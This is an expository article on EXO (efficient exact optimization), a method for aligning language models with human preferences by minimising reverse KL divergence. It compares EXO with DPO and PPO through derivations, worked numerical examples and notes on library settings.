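# EXO (Efficient Exact Optimization): aligning language models by minimising the reverse KL divergence

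## The alignment objective and the two directions of KL divergence

EXO (efficient exact optimization) is a method for training a language model on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in February 2024 in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* and presented it that summer at ICML, a machine learning conference. Seven of the eight authors worked at Tsinghua University and one at the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They claim that, given enough samples, EXO moves a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning would, and that the popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), yields a worse approximation of the same ideal model. Both claims depend on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and on the order of its two arguments.

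### From preference pairs to an objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for a prompt $x$ the model defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy.

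Immediately after pre-training, the policy continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first turned such models into popular assistants. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", which now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. EXO belongs to the part of post-training that uses human preferences.

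The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good responses. This yields the SFT policy $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. They then sample two responses to a prompt from this policy and ask a person which is better. The chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for each response, and sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

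$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3.2 means about 96%. The reward model is a network, often the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, which DPO later uses.

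The last stage trains a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, starting from $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. For a single prompt, the alignment objective is

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}}),$$

and the full objective averages this over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT policy, with $D$ the KL divergence (defined below) and $\beta > 0$ the strength of the penalty.

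One reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from responses like those of the SFT policy, and its scores become unreliable for responses that are very different. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give another reason in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, which would apply even if the reward model were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie), so fully successful training would destroy the variety of the original model.

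Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise $J$ directly because generating text involves sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. Policy gradient methods are the usual solution. They sample responses from the current policy, score each by its reward minus $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{sft}})$, and raise or lower its log probability according to the score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most RLHF work used at the time, also limits the size of each update and compares each sample's score with the prediction of a learned value function.

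PPO has a reputation for being hard to tune. Gradient estimates from a limited number of samples are noisy, the value function is difficult to fit, and training requires generating new text as the policy changes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a publicly released PPO model on dialogue and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter base model. They were promoting a rival method, and one bad public model is weak evidence about PPO done well. But in a general textbook, Lambert also describes RLHF as far more expensive than plain fine-tuning and its optimisation as hard to control.

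### The optimal policy and the DPO loss

The alignment objective has a known maximiser, provided that the policy can be any distribution at all:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This optimal policy is the SFT policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. As $\beta$ increases, the reward has less influence and $\pi^*$ stays closer to $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the SFT policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

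The formula for $\pi^*$ cannot be used directly. Its normaliser $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which means about $10^{470}$ terms for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The formula also does not give the next-token probabilities that a language model needs to generate text.

Rafailov and colleagues got around $Z$ by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

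$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, leaving a preference probability in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. They then put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the human choices by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is

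$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The margin $u$ measures how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the chosen response $y_w$ than that of the rejected response $y_l$ since training began. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, so $u = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each step pushes the log probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The procedure needs no separate reward model or value function, and no text generation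 during training.

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ needs care because the formula for $\pi^*$ comes from a search over all distributions, while a network of fixed size that generates text left to right can represent only some of them. If $\pi^*$ is not among those, training can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on the measure of distance.

### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses, the KL divergence is

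$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the first argument supplies the weights in the average. With the optimal policy as the target, the two directions are

- reverse KL, $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, with the trained policy first;
- forward KL, $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the optimal policy first.

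(The penalty inside the alignment objective, $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$, also has the trained policy first, but it measures distance from the starting point. The argument about EXO and DPO concerns distance from $\pi^*$.)

Reverse KL averages over the responses the trained policy produces. It heavily penalises producing responses that are very unlikely under $\pi^*$, but only lightly penalises missing a whole group of good responses. A policy that cannot match the target therefore tends to concentrate on one or a few of the target's high-probability regions, which is called mode-seeking. Forward KL averages over the responses $\pi^*$ would produce, so it heavily penalises leaving out anything likely under $\pi^*$. The resulting fit is mass-covering, meaning that it spreads over every region the target supports, even if some probability lands on poor responses in between. Ji and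 colleagues call this "mean-seeking" and argue that DPO in its general form minimises the forward KL.

If the trained policy can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, both divergences are zero at $\pi^*$, so they share the same ideal end point. The choice of direction can still affect how the policy changes during training. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 toward positive sentiment using several divergences, with a target of the same form as $\pi^*$. Reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and low diversity. Across their tasks, forward KL was at the opposite extreme, with low scores and high diversity. In a separate test, they gave the model and the target the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. The reverse-KL run still lost diversity early, but later recovered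 it and covered the rest of the target.

Those runs differed in more than the direction of the KL divergence. When the task was to make the model use a particular word, training on forward KL did worse than the other methods even when measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that noise in its training signal was the cause. Comparing two trained models therefore does not isolate the effect of direction, and the same is true of any comparison of EXO with DPO.

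### Reward maximisation as reverse KL minimisation

EXO rests on an identity that links the alignment objective to one of the two directions. For a single prompt, write out the penalty as an average over the policy's own responses:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Replace $r$ by $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, which is the same number, and merge the logarithms:

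$$J(\pi_\theta) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \right].$$

By the definition of the optimal policy, the numerator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Substituting this and moving $\log Z(x)$ out of the average gives

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so maximising the alignment objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, even if the network cannot reach $\pi^*$. Of any two policies, the one with the higher objective has the lower reverse KL, and the gradient of the objective is $-\beta$ times the gradient of the reverse KL. The forward KL has no such relation to the objective.

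The identity was already familiar in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that rewards a policy for staying random, before Ji and colleagues used it. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives that variant's objective from a KL divergence, and *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) writes it explicitly as a reverse KL to a distribution built from exponentiated reward. Korbak and colleagues applied the result to language models in 2022. Rafailov and colleagues use it as a step in the appendix that derives $\pi^*$, and also to diagnose instability in PPO. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward would steady the gradient without changing the optimum, but PPO has to estimate that quantity with its value function. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the proof only "for completeness".

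Ji and colleagues cite two of these works, say that earlier authors treated the equivalence "only for analysis purposes", and claim to be the first to derive a practical way to optimise it. That claim is too strong as worded, because Go and colleagues had already trained models by minimising this reverse KL a year earlier, and showed that their gradient is the usual RLHF gradient up to a constant factor. The identity also implies that anyone who runs PPO on the alignment objective is seeking the same minimum. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that EXO estimates the reverse KL on responses drawn from the fixed SFT policy, so that training needs only ordinary backpropagation and no samples from the changing policy.

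### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The SFT policy gives each a probability of 1/3, the rewards are 3.2, 0 and 3.2, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = (e^{3.2} + 1 + e^{3.2})/3 \approx 16.7$ and $\log Z \approx 2.81$. The optimal policy gives the two good responses, A and C, a probability of about 0.49 each, and the bad response, B, about 0.02.

Now suppose that the network can represent only two policies, a concentrated one (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and a spread one (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

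| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.14 | 2.13 |
| KL penalty to the SFT policy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Alignment objective (higher is better) | **2.23** | 2.13 |
| Reverse KL to π* (lower is better) | **0.58** | 0.68 |
| Forward KL to π* (lower is better) | 1.24 | **0.32** |

The two directions rank the policies differently. Forward KL is much lower for the spread policy, because the concentrated one gives C a probability of 0.02 where $\pi^*$ gives it 0.49, which alone adds 1.57 to the sum. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated policy (0.58 against 0.68), because the spread one produces the bad answer a third of the time. The alignment objective equals 2.81 minus the reverse KL, so it is higher for the concentrated policy (2.23 against 2.13).

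The concentrated policy's advantage is slight, though, and it depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1.2$ the concentrated policy scores 2.05 and the spread one still scores 2.13, so the spread policy now has both the higher objective and the lower reverse KL. Minimising the reverse KL leads to concentration only when the reward gained outweighs the penalty for moving away from the SFT policy.

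## How EXO works

EXO minimises the reverse KL $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$ without reinforcement learning. It reweights samples from the frozen SFT policy to avoid sampling from the changing policy, and normalises over a handful of responses instead of all possible ones to avoid computing the normaliser $Z(x)$.

### From the reverse KL to a loss over K responses

Importance sampling computes an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample with the ratio of its two probabilities. Here the weight is $w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)$, and the reverse KL becomes

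$$D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[ w(y) \log \frac{w(y)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)} \right].$$

The samples no longer depend on $\theta$. Only the weights do, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate those.

$Z(x)$ is still there, but it is itself an average under the SFT policy, of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the same samples can estimate it. Ji and colleagues draw $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ and define two distributions over them, one from the policy and one from the reward model:

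$$p_\theta(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_\pi \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\beta_\pi \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_j \mid x)}\big)}, \qquad p_r(i) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta_r)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta_r)}.$$

With $\beta_\pi = 1$ and $\beta_r = \beta$, the numerators are just $w(y_i)$ and $e^{r/\beta}$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, with the policy's distribution first:

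$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO-rw}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:K} \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[ \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(i) \log \frac{p_\theta(i)}{p_r(i)} \right].$$

A developer can generate the responses, score them and record their SFT log probabilities before training starts. Each training step then only has to compute the log probabilities of the $K$ responses under the current policy. $K$ must be at least 2, because with $K = 1$ both distributions put probability 1 on the same response and the loss is always zero.

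### Splitting β in two

The standard objective has one coefficient, $\beta$, and EXO has two, with $\beta = \beta_\pi \beta_r$. Dividing the reward by $\beta_r$ sharpens or flattens the target. Multiplying the log ratio by $\beta_\pi$ amounts to replacing the policy with a tempered version of itself,

$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta_\pi}\, \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)^{1-\beta_\pi}.$$

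At $\beta_\pi = 0.5$, $\tilde{\pi}_\theta$ is the normalised geometric mean of the trained policy and the SFT policy. EXO's underlying objective is the expected reward of $\tilde{\pi}_\theta$ minus $\beta_r D(\tilde{\pi}_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$.

Ji and colleagues prove that, for a policy of unlimited capacity, splitting $\beta$ into $\beta_\pi$ and $\beta_r$ does not change the optimum. The best tempered policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\, e^{r/\beta_r}$. Solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\, e^{r/(\beta_r \beta_\pi)}$, which is $\pi^*$ for $\beta = \beta_\pi \beta_r$. DPO applies the whole coefficient to the policy's log ratio ($\beta_\pi = \beta$, $\beta_r = 1$), while PPO applies it to the reward ($\beta_\pi = 1$, $\beta_r = \beta$).

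The proof assumes a network with unlimited capacity, but Ji and colleagues' argument against DPO concerns networks that cannot represent $\pi^*$. For such a network, the weights that give the best tempered policy need not give the best $\pi_\theta$, which is the policy users get. EXO targets the standard alignment objective only at $\beta_\pi = 1$, but Ji and colleagues recommend 0.5.

### What the theorem guarantees, and what happens at K = 4

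The word "exact" in the method's name refers to a theorem about large $K$. Ji and colleagues prove that, as $K \to \infty$,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO-rw}} = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\tilde{\pi}_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*_{\beta_r})\big] = -\frac{1}{\beta_r} \nabla_\theta J_{\beta_r}(\tilde{\pi}_\theta),$$

where $\pi^*_{\beta_r}$ is the optimal policy for coefficient $\beta_r$ and $J_{\beta_r}$ is the alignment objective with that coefficient. The result holds at every $\theta$ and for any architecture, so it covers the whole of training and does not require that the network can reach the optimum.

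The proof sets $\beta_\pi = 1$ and $\beta_r = \beta$. By the law of large numbers, the average of the weights $w(y_j)$ approaches its mean under the SFT policy, which is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$, and the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches $Z(x)$. So for large $K$, $p_\theta(i)$ is close to $w(y_i)/K$ and $p_r(i)$ is close to $e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}/(K Z(x))$. The factors of $1/K$ cancel inside the logarithm, and the loss becomes the importance-sampling estimate of the reverse KL.

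The EXO experiments use $K = 4$ or $8$. With so few samples, the denominators are noisy, and the expected value of a quotient is not the quotient of the expected values. Estimating with such quotients is called self-normalised importance sampling, and it is biased at any finite $K$. The expected EXO loss therefore differs from the reverse KL, and their gradients may point in different directions.

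The three-response example shows that this can matter. At $\beta = 1.2$ the spread policy has the lower reverse KL. The expected EXO loss, with $\beta_\pi = 1$ and $\beta_r = 1.2$, comes out as follows:

| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expected EXO loss, K = 2 | **0.29** | 0.31 |
| Expected EXO loss, K = 4 | 0.50 | **0.45** |
| Reverse KL (K → ∞) | 0.58 | **0.52** |

EXO ranks the policies in the wrong order with two samples. Four samples give the correct order, though both values are still about 14% too low.

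Four samples can cover most of the possibilities when there are only three responses, but they cover almost none of the space of real text. Suppose training has moved the policy to a KL divergence of 5 from the SFT policy. A typical response from the trained policy is then around $e^5 \approx 150$ times likelier under it than under the SFT policy, so only about one SFT sample in 150 resembles what the model now writes. A set of four will usually contain none of these, and the normalisation ignores their absence, rescaling the weights of the sampled responses to sum to 1. A smaller $\beta_\pi$ reduces the problem (at 0.5, a weight of 150 becomes about 12) but departs from the standard objective.

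If the network can represent $\pi^*$, the bias does not change the optimum. For any $K \geq 2$, the loss reaches zero only when the two distributions agree on every possible set of draws, which requires $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. However, the forward KL would have the same optimum in this case. The bias matters when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, which is the situation that motivates EXO. Ji and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the bias and variance of EXO, DPO and PPO to future work, so the support for using a small $K$ comes from their experiments.

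### Reading the gradient

For one prompt and one set of $K$ responses, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(k) \left( D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_r) - \log \frac{p_\theta(k)}{p_r(k)} \right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

(Ji and colleagues' version omits the factor $\beta_\pi$, which changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.)

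The logarithm measures how much $p_\theta$ overweights response $k$ relative to the share the reward model would give it. The divergence $D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_r)$ is the average of this logarithm under $p_\theta$. A training step therefore raises the log probability of responses that are less overweighted than average and lowers that of the rest. The coefficients sum to zero, and each is zero when $p_\theta = p_r$.

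EXO's gradient is very close to a policy gradient. Apart from a constant shared by all $K$ responses, $-\log(p_\theta(k)/p_r(k))$ equals $r(x,y_k)/\beta_r - \beta_\pi \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{sft}})$, which is the reward with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. EXO uses the average of this score over the $K$ responses to the same prompt in place of PPO's value function.

In an example with four responses, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ and $\beta_r = 0.1$, as recommended. At the start of training every $p_\theta(k)$ is 1/4, and the coefficients pushing the log probabilities are +1.88, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.88, proportional to each reward's difference from the mean. The target $p_r$ is far more lopsided and gives the best response more than 99.99%, because at $\beta_r = 0.1$ one extra point of reward multiplies a response's share by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

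A drawback of the factor $p_\theta(k)$ in front is that a response with a tiny share under the policy receives almost no push, however high its reward.

### Training on preference pairs

Many developers have only preference pairs and no reward model. For them Ji and colleagues set $K = 2$, with the chosen and rejected responses as the two samples. The policy's distribution over the pair is then $(\sigma(u), \sigma(-u))$, where $u$ is the margin from the DPO loss with $\beta_\pi$ in the place of $\beta$. In the place of $p_r$ they put the human label. A label of (1, 0) would make the KL divergence infinite, so they smooth it to $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.001$:

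$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO-pref}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[ \sigma(u) \log \frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\varepsilon} + \sigma(-u) \log \frac{\sigma(-u)}{\varepsilon} \right].$$

The theory still assumes that the SFT policy generated both responses in each preference pair, but public preference datasets often contain text from other models. In that case, Ji and colleagues first fine-tune the SFT policy on the chosen responses. This reduces the mismatch between the policy and the data but cannot eliminate it, because the rejected responses came from the same unknown source.

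Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO-pref}}}{du} = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(u - m), \qquad m = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \approx 6.91,$$

where DPO has $-\sigma(-u)$. A negative value means that training widens the margin.

| Margin u | EXO-pref | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.08 | −0.99 |
| −2 | −0.94 | −0.88 |
| 0 | −1.73 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
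| 5 | −0.013 | −0.007 |
| 6.91 | 0 | −0.001 |

At the start of training, when every margin $u$ is zero, EXO-pref's gradient is about 3.5 times DPO's. This does not make its steps 3.5 times larger, because both methods used Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size. The relative weight of different pairs matters more. As $u$ falls, EXO-pref's loss levels off at about 6.91 while DPO's keeps growing. So unlike DPO, EXO-pref gives almost no weight to badly misranked pairs and the most weight to pairs with margins near zero.

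This is a flaw if the pair is labelled correctly, because EXO-pref leaves the policy's error in place. If the annotator mislabelled the pair, ignoring it is sensible, whereas DPO will keep pushing the policy toward the worse response at nearly full strength. Pairs should rarely reach a margin of −5, though, because at $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ this means that training has shifted the odds of the pair by a factor of 22,000 toward the rejected response.

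EXO-pref also stops at a finite margin, whereas DPO would widen it without limit. EXO-pref stops because its labels are smoothed, not because it uses the reverse KL divergence. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive both losses from one family and show that the forward KL divergence with the same smoothed labels gives $-(1-\varepsilon) \log \sigma(u) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-u)$, which becomes the DPO loss as $\varepsilon \to 0$. For a single pair, this smoothed DPO loss also has its minimum at $u = m$. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a loss of this kind as "cDPO", for conservative DPO.

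### When annotators disagree

For a single labelled pair, the same margin minimises both smoothed losses. When people disagree about which response is better, the best margins differ, and EXO-pref departs from the optimal policy even if the network has unlimited capacity. The calculation below derives this from the pairwise loss.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of annotators prefer response A to response B, and let $u$ be the margin of A over B. With probability $q$ the label favours A and the gradient is $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)(u - m)$. Otherwise the label favours B and the gradient is $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)(u + m)$. The average is

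$$\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(u - (2q-1)m\big),$$

which is zero at $u = (2q-1)m$. For $q = 0.7$ that gives $u = 2.76$ and an implied preference of $\sigma(2.76) = 0.94$. DPO's average gradient is $\sigma(u) - q$, so DPO recovers 0.70. (Smoothing DPO's labels with the same $\varepsilon$ changes this only to 0.6996.) At $q = 0.6$ EXO-pref arrives at 0.80, and at $q = 0.9$ at 0.996.

This happens because the reverse KL contains the logarithm of the target. Averaging the loss over conflicting labels averages the logarithms of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the result depends heavily on how small $\varepsilon$ is. The forward KL is linear in the target, so conflicting labels average to $q$. Han and colleagues first write the pairwise losses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ and then substitute $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. That substitution is nearly harmless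 for DPO, but it changes the answer for EXO.

EXO-rw avoids the problem. A reward model trained on the same comparisons gives A and B rewards that differ by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so with $\beta_r = 1$ EXO-rw's target for the pair is 0.70. The theorem about exact optimisation therefore applies to EXO-rw but not to EXO-pref, which has $K = 2$ and a different target.

A dataset rarely contains many labels for one pair, so the calculation applies only when a network generalises over many similar pairs and training runs to convergence. Still, it suggests that the same $\beta_\pi$ does not regularise EXO-pref and DPO equally. At $q = 0.7$, EXO-pref's best margin is 3.3 times DPO's, as if its $\beta$ were less than a third as large. This difference affects any experiment that gives both methods the same settings.

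### Settings and software

Ji and colleagues published their code on GitHub as exact-optimization. They trained for one epoch with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 64, and used $K = 4$ for EXO-rw outside the sentiment task. They recommend $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ and $\beta_r = 0.1$, which give an overall $\beta$ of 0.05.

Most people who try EXO will probably use it through TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library. As of 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists EXO-pref as the loss type "exo_pair". This option takes ordinary preference pairs, although the full method uses more than two SFT completions, according to the page. EasyDeL, another training library, has a configuration option with the same name.

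"exo_pair" requires a label_smoothing value above zero, but the default is 0, so it has to be set explicitly. The recommended value is 0.001. The recipe for reproducing the EXO paper in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* does not set label_smoothing. It also sets beta to 0.1, which Ji and colleagues used only for the sentiment task, and leaves the number of epochs at TRL's default of three.

In Robust DPO, a variant built for noisy labels, the same label_smoothing parameter is the probability that an annotator's label is flipped, typically 0.1. In EXO it sets $m$. Raising it from the recommended 0.001 to 0.1 would lower $m$ from 6.91 to 2.20, and the implied preference at $q = 0.7$ from 0.94 to 0.71. No single value recovers every $q$, but 0.1 comes much closer than 0.001 for pairs on which people moderately disagree.

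## Does DPO minimise the forward KL, and does it matter?

Ji and colleagues argue against DPO in four steps:

1. In its general form, DPO minimises the forward KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$.
2. A language model cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so the two directions of KL lead to different policies.
3. With such a model, forward KL spreads probability onto poor responses, while reverse KL concentrates it on good ones.
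4. Users are better off with the concentrated policy.

Theorists have since confirmed that DPO can fail when the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$, but they attribute the failures to causes other than the direction of the KL.

### Three uses of "reverse KL"

Some papers call DPO a reverse-KL method, referring to the penalty $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$ in the alignment objective, which Ji and colleagues also call a reverse KL. This does not contradict the first step, which concerns the divergence from $\pi^*$. PPO, DPO and EXO all start from an objective with this penalty, so it does not distinguish them.

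Two other papers label the directions of the KL divergence differently from Ji and colleagues, but only the terminology differs. Han and colleagues, whose f-PO family contains both the DPO and EXO losses, order the arguments differently and so swap the two labels. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses "reverse-KL" for a divergence that has the true preference probabilities first, which Ji and colleagues call forward.

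### What DPO fits

To compare DPO with EXO, Ji and colleagues extend DPO to $K$ responses scored by a reward model. With the same two distributions $p_\theta$ and $p_r$ as in EXO-rw, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-rw}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:K} \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[ -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_r(i) \log p_\theta(i) \right].$$

Up to a constant this is $D(p_r \,\|\, p_\theta)$, the EXO-rw loss with its arguments swapped. Ji and colleagues prove that, as $K \to \infty$,

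$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-rw}} = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\pi^*_{\beta_r} \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_\theta)\big].$$

The proof follows the one for EXO. For large $K$, $p_r(i)$ approaches $\pi^*_{\beta_r}(y_i \mid x)$ divided by $K \pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x)$, which turns an average over SFT samples into an average over the optimal policy.

Ordinary DPO is the case $K = 2$ with the human label (1, 0) in the place of $p_r$. The hard label matters little, because conflicting labels average out under DPO. The small $K$ matters more. Gopalan and co-authors show that, with enough labelled pairs, DPO minimises

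$$\sum_{(x,\,y,\,y')} n_{x,y,y'}\; d\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset contains the pair, $p^*$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under the true reward, $p_\theta = \sigma(u)$ is the probability the policy implies, and $d$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The target comes first, so DPO does use the forward direction. But it fits preference probabilities one pair at a time, not a distribution over all responses.

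In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the difference can change which policy DPO favours. If the three possible pairs are equally common, the average divergence is 0.35 for the spread policy and 0.60 for the concentrated one. DPO then favours the spread policy, as the forward KL does, while the alignment objective favours the concentrated one. But pairs of the two good responses, A and C, may be rare, perhaps because developers discard near-ties. Once A-B pairs outnumber A-C pairs by more than about 2.4 to 1, DPO's loss is lower for the concentrated policy. So whether ordinary DPO spreads or concentrates depends partly on which pairs people chose to label.

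### Is DPO mode-seeking?

Two months after EXO appeared, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) put DPO in the opposite category, mode-seeking, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They sort training methods by whether a method samples new responses from the current policy, and whether it explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. DPO does only the second. They class methods that only raise the probability of good responses as mode-covering, and prove that the offline versions of these methods minimise a forward KL to a reweighted SFT policy.

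They state outright that DPO does not minimise the reverse KL. They argue that when training lowers the probability of a rejected response, most of that probability moves to responses the current policy already favours. The lemma they prove is weaker than the label "mode-seeking" suggests. It guarantees only that, for any model, there is some set of pairs on which pushing down the rejected responses widens the gap between chosen and rejected at least as fast as leaving them alone.

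The gradient of DPO-rw shows how DPO can be classified both as a forward-KL method and as mode-seeking. A training step moves the log probability of response $k$ in proportion to $p_r(k) - p_\theta(k)$, so it pushes down every response for which $p_\theta(k)$ exceeds $p_r(k)$. With $K = 2$ and a hard label, this is DPO's push up on the chosen response and down on the rejected one. With $\beta_\pi = 1$, the contributions from $p_\theta$ average out as $K$ grows, because the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero. The gradient then becomes that of supervised training on SFT samples weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is one of the methods Tajwar and colleagues call mode-covering. The limit in which DPO-rw minimises the forward KL therefore removes the downward push for which DPO was called mode-seeking.

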